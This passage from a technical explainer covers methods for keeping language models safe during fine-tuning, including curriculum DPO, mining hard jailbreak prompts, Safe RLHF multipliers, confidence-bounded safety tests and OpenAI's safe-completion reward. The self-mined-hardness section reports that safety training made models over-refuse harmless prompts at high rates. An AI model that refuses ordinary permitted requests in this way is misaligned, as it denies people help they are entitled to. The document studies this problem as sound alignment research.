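Here $e$ is the encoder's numerical representation of a text. A high $m$ means the model already answers much like the safe response, so the pair is easy. The curriculum sorts the pairs from easy to hard, splits them into three stages, and gradually adds harder ones within each stage. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model.

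Changing the reference model restores some of the training signal. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $h$ measures how much more the model favours the safe response than the reference does. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, this factor is 0.5 when training starts and falls to 0.007 once $h$ reaches 50. A new reference resets $h$ to zero and the factor to 0.5, even on pairs the model already gets right.

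Kumar, Smith and Yadav tested the method on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety guardrails others had removed. Compared with ordinary DPO, the method reduced harmful responses on unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 points, from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the success rate of five jailbreak attacks by 16.5 points, from 37.4% to 20.9%, averaged over three training runs. (The abstract on the ICML 2026 page for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gives earlier figures of 16% and 20% for these reductions.) Much of the 13.6-point drop comes from Qwen3-8B, whose harmful responses fell by 24.8 points, compared with about 8 for each of the other models.

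Introducing harder pairs gradually seems to matter more than changing the reference. Gradual sampling in a single stage with a fixed reference cut harmful responses by 9.7 points, while three stages with new references but random order within each stage cut them by about 4.5 points.

The method also helped with kinds of harm that were rare in the training prompts. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of those prompts, but the rate of harmful responses in that category fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. The order in which a developer presents safety data can matter a great deal even for topics with a small share of the data.

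The benefit for a model like the one in the running example is much less clear. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same models with their guardrails intact, ordinary DPO already left almost no harmful responses on most tests. The curriculum's largest improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%, in a single run. Sorting the existing pairs does not make any of them harder. The curriculum also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

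### Selecting prompts by the model's own failures

A developer whose model is already safe has to search for prompts that still draw harmful responses. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had the model answer each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times. Three classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful, and a prompt's difficulty was the fraction of its responses judged harmful. Gupta, Shah and Zhang then fine-tuned the model on the hardest prompts, training it to imitate one of its own safe responses to each.

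For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts never produced a harmful response and so had nothing to teach by this measure. Another five always did, which left no safe response to imitate. Of the 2,388 usable prompts, the easier half contributed little, since the model had failed on most of them in at most three of 64 attempts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang therefore compared training on the hardest half of the usable prompts with training on a random half:

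| Training data | Jailbreak success | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, with harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, with harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

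Training on hard prompts alone made the model much safer but much less useful, because it learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. In the last two rows, half of the training prompts are harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful response. Adding these restored some of the lost usefulness, but the model still refused more harmless prompts of every kind than it had before training. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern and over-refused even more.

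Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no over-refusal. The two results may not conflict, because Kumar and colleagues started from models without guardrails and measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, rather than with long jailbreak-style role-play prompts. A developer who adds hard safety prompts should therefore test for over-refusal on harmless prompts written in the same style, and probably include some in training.

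Training on the hardest half of the prompts reduced the share of harmful responses to plainly harmful requests, from 1.1% to 0.1% on ClearHarm. This is some evidence that easy harmful requests can be dropped from the mixture, although nothing else in this training was pushing the model away from refusal.

Hard prompts would also raise harmlessness's effective share. If the model is safe 80% of the time on the new prompts, 83% of its GRPO groups contain both safe and unsafe responses, compared with 15% when it is safe 98% of the time. The developer should track scores on the new prompts separately, because otherwise the drop in the average score would look like forgetting.

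The search takes a lot of compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues generated 320,000 responses to find 2,388 usable prompts, or 134 responses for each. Fewer attempts per prompt would miss many failures. If the model fails on a request 2% of the time, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of exposing a failure, while eight have a 15% chance. Difficulty also depends on the current model, so a developer would have to repeat the search during a long run, and finding each usable prompt would take more responses as the model became safer.

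## Safety as a constraint or a condition on reward

With floors and worst-task weighting, harmlessness still competes with the other objectives for training. A developer can instead require a minimum level of safety and let the model improve at everything else as long as it meets that requirement. In the running example, the requirement might be that at most 3% of responses to harmful requests are unsafe. No gain in mathematics could then make up for exceeding that limit.

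### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to language models. Their annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or harmful after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers used these judgements to train two models. The reward model $R$ scores helpfulness, and the cost model $C$ gives harmful responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. Training then aims for

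$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le c$$

where $c$ is the limit on average cost. The algorithm turns the limit into a penalty by maximising $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price for breaking the limit. Harmlessness has $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the total weight. As training goes on, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

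$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C}_k - c)$$

Here $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

The table shows a short sequence with the settings from Dai and colleagues' third round ($\alpha = 0.04$, a limit of −3 and a starting multiplier of 1). The costs are invented, and each stays constant for 50 updates.

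| Updates | Average cost | Multiplier at the end | Harmlessness's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1–50 | −5, within the limit | 0.20 | 16% |
| 51–100 | −2, over the limit | 0.33 | 25% |
| 101–150 | −2, over the limit | 0.91 | 48% |
| 151–200 | −4, within the limit | 0.32 | 24% |

A satisfied objective therefore loses emphasis under this method too. It also regains emphasis slowly, because the update multiplies each change by $\lambda$. If the average cost had stayed at −5 for 200 updates, the multiplier would have dropped to about 0.06. At a cost of −2, it would then have needed about 400 updates to return to 1.

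Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, the rate was 2.45%, and human and GPT-4 judges also found the model more helpful. The adaptive multiplier balanced helpfulness and safety better than any of seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Part of the overall gain may come from better prompts. The model soon handled most of the original safety prompts well, so from the second round the researchers added new ones that exposed its remaining weaknesses.

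### Required levels compared with progress

An average cost of −3 is hard to interpret. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set limits on the rate of violations instead. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, also uses rates, with a simple update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(v - \varepsilon), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 10$$

where $v$ is the estimated rate of harmful responses, $\varepsilon$ is the limit and $\eta$ is 0.5. With a 3% limit, a model that is 98% safe lowers the multiplier by 0.005 per step until it reaches zero. A model that has settled at 95% raises it by 0.01 per step, to 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 200.

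| Situation | Absolute learning progress | Limit of 3% unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness is flat at 98% | Low share | Multiplier falls |
| It slides slowly from 98% to 95% | Share hardly changes | Multiplier rises once safety is below 97% |
| It settles at 95% | Low share, as at 98% | Multiplier keeps rising |
| Mathematics starts to improve faster | Share falls | No change |

The difference matters most when harmlessness declines slowly. The constraint compares harmlessness with a fixed standard, not with its recent level or with gains on other tasks, and the pressure to improve it grows for as long as the model misses that standard. Schedulers based on advantages also respond to the current level of harmlessness, but they can still favor a task with larger advantages.

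A constraint protects only the level the developer has chosen. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, the multiplier keeps falling while failures rise from 2% to 5%. A limit close to the current failure rate protects more, but noise in the measured rate will then push the multiplier up and down.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the best multiplier is zero when a model optimised for helpfulness alone would already meet the limit. A model that meets the limit now may still need a penalty, because further helpfulness training could push it over. The paper's method calculates the multiplier once and uses it to choose among a frozen model's responses. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier during training measures only the current cost, so it can remove the penalty too early.

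### Delay and oscillation

The usual multiplier update is an integral controller, the control-engineering term for a controller that adds up past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this can make both the cost and the multiplier oscillate. The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The strong penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and the multiplier falls until the cost crosses the limit again, so the penalty is weakest just when a new violation begins.

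Their remedy adds two terms. If $g$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda(t) = \alpha \int g \, dt + \beta\, g + \gamma\, \frac{dg}{dt}$$

The middle term reacts to the size of the current violation without waiting for violations to accumulate. The last term reacts to the rate of change, as learning-progress rules do. However, it raises the penalty when safety is getting worse, whereas a signed progress rule would cut harmlessness's share. In simulated robot tasks, the extra terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. The rate-of-change term would be harder to use for harmlessness, because over short periods a safety score near its maximum changes by less than its noise.

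### Multipliers that have no effect under GRPO

Under GRPO, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ may have no effect on the model. Suppose the reward on a harmful request is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The gap between safe and unsafe rewards grows in proportion to $1+\lambda$, but so does the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the multiplier cancels out. One unsafe response among 16 gets an advantage of about −3.9 whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 10.

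Han observed this in a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model gave harmful responses to 10.2% of held-out adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO without a limit. Girgis and colleagues show that when rewards and costs share a prompt, the common standard deviation also distorts the balance among them. To fix this, they standardise each objective separately and then apply the multipliers.

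Han combined this solution with a correction for errors in the scoring model. A multiplier holds the measured rate at the limit, so if the scorer misses a third of unsafe responses, a 2% limit allows a true rate of 3%. In Han's experiment, the scorer overstated refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal) by 16 percentage points. The multiplier for over-refusal therefore rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 even though the model refused very few harmless requests, and this worked against the limit on harm. With the scores corrected, harmful responses fell to 4.8%, averaged over three runs. Over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 held-out harmless prompts, although Han reports at most 2% on 400 harmless queries.

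Even a working multiplier can't make a mastered prompt useful, because it multiplies an advantage of zero. Han avoided this problem by training only on harmful requests to which the starting model gave both harmful and acceptable responses; 130 of the 598 candidates qualified. A multiplier also can't bring back prompts that a scheduler has removed. If the share of harmlessness prompts drops from a third to 3.3%, each correction must be ten times as large to restore harmlessness's average contribution. That takes a multiplier of 9, close to Han's maximum of 10.

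### Rare harm behind a safe average

The average cost of a model's responses can meet the limit while many of them are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of 0, but the second response is unsafe. The paper calls this "safety compensation".

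The problem is greatest when harm is rare. Suppose each safe response has a cost of −5, each unsafe one has a cost of 20, and the limit on the average cost is −3. If 2% of responses are unsafe, the average is −4.5. If that share rises to 5%, the average is −3.75, which is still within the limit, so the multiplier keeps falling. It starts to rise only when more than 8% of responses are unsafe.

Peng and colleagues found such a gap in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained with Safe RLHF. Its average cost was −6.92, well below zero, but only 76.74% of its responses were safe according to the cost model. Their own method counts only positive costs, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The penalty applies only to unsafe responses, and it can rise but never fall, so a long period of good behaviour doesn't weaken it. The model trained with this method gave safe responses 91.46%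 of the time and became slightly more helpful than it was before training.

A limit on the rate of unsafe responses also prevents this compensation, but it counts a mild failure the same as a catastrophic one. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs and can give extra weight to the worst responses. It reports responses that are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful. But the constraint as written adds up only the improvements over a reference model, so a large improvement in ordinary responses could satisfy it while the worst responses got worse, unless the worst ones are weighted heavily.

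### A safety test with a statistical guarantee

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on prompts that they set aside before training. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model against a stricter version of the limit, so that it is likely to pass. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

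$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of test responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of their costs, and $t$ depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the safety limit. Thirty trials without a failure are only just enough to rule out a true failure rate above 10%. In another comparison, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the researchers trained only one model per method for each limit.

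Such a test could catch a decline that the multiplier had failed to prevent, but it needs enough prompts. If the limit is 3% unsafe responses and the model's true rate is 2%, the model has a 50% chance of passing at 90% confidence with about 320 prompts, and a 90% chance with about 1,300.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, so individual responses can still be harmful. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and attackers have reason to choose prompts that don't. Finally, it depends on the cost model. Unlike Dai and colleagues, the HC-RLHF researchers trained theirs only on comparisons between responses. Adding the same number to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well, so a cost of zero might not mark the boundary between safe and harmful. A developer would have to check that boundary against human labels before relying on the guarantee.

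### Rewards that make safety a condition

A developer can also build the requirement into the reward for each response. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how they did this for GPT-5. On safety-related prompts, the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A response can also score well on $h$ by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

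For example, detailed instructions for a weapon might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a refusal with useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives the instructions a reward of 0 and the refusal 0.6. A weighted sum with 10% on safety gives the instructions 0.9 and the refusal 0.64, so it favours the instructions. Lowering the safety weight can reverse the ranking under a sum. A product has no separate safety weight, and multiplying either score by a positive constant changes every reward in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same.

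The condition is strict only for severe violations. A fully helpful response with a minor violation might have $s = 0.7$ and earn 0.7, more than the safe refusal in the example. Whether such a response earns more than a refusal therefore depends on how harshly the grader scores borderline responses.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with training a model either to comply or to refuse. In a controlled experiment, they gave both models the same architecture and amount of safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could be legitimate or harmful, and about as safe on other prompts. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers judged 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less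 helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 Thinking also scored 9 percentage points higher than the refusal-trained o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were less severe. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method. But that experiment also changed the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

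### How safety prompts can still lose their share

The product reward has a benefit under GRPO, because a group of fully safe responses can still differ in helpfulness and so produce a gradient. Harmful requests therefore keep changing the model after it has stopped giving unsafe responses. A progress-driven scheduler may also sample these requests for longer, since their reward can rise until helpfulness levels off too.

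When reward is the product of safety and helpfulness, average reward can rise while safety declines. Suppose average safety drops from 0.98 to 0.95 while average helpfulness rises from 0.60 to 0.65. If the two vary independently, average reward rises from about 0.59 to 0.62, and the scheduler records progress. A developer would need to track safety separately to notice the decline.

Once helpfulness levels off, the scheduler can cut the share of safety-related prompts as it would for any other flat objective. A rule that counts only improvements and sets no minimum share would stop sampling those prompts, and the condition would then apply to no responses. Yuan and colleagues kept the amount of safety training equal in their controlled experiment, so their results don't show how much the model needs to stay safe.
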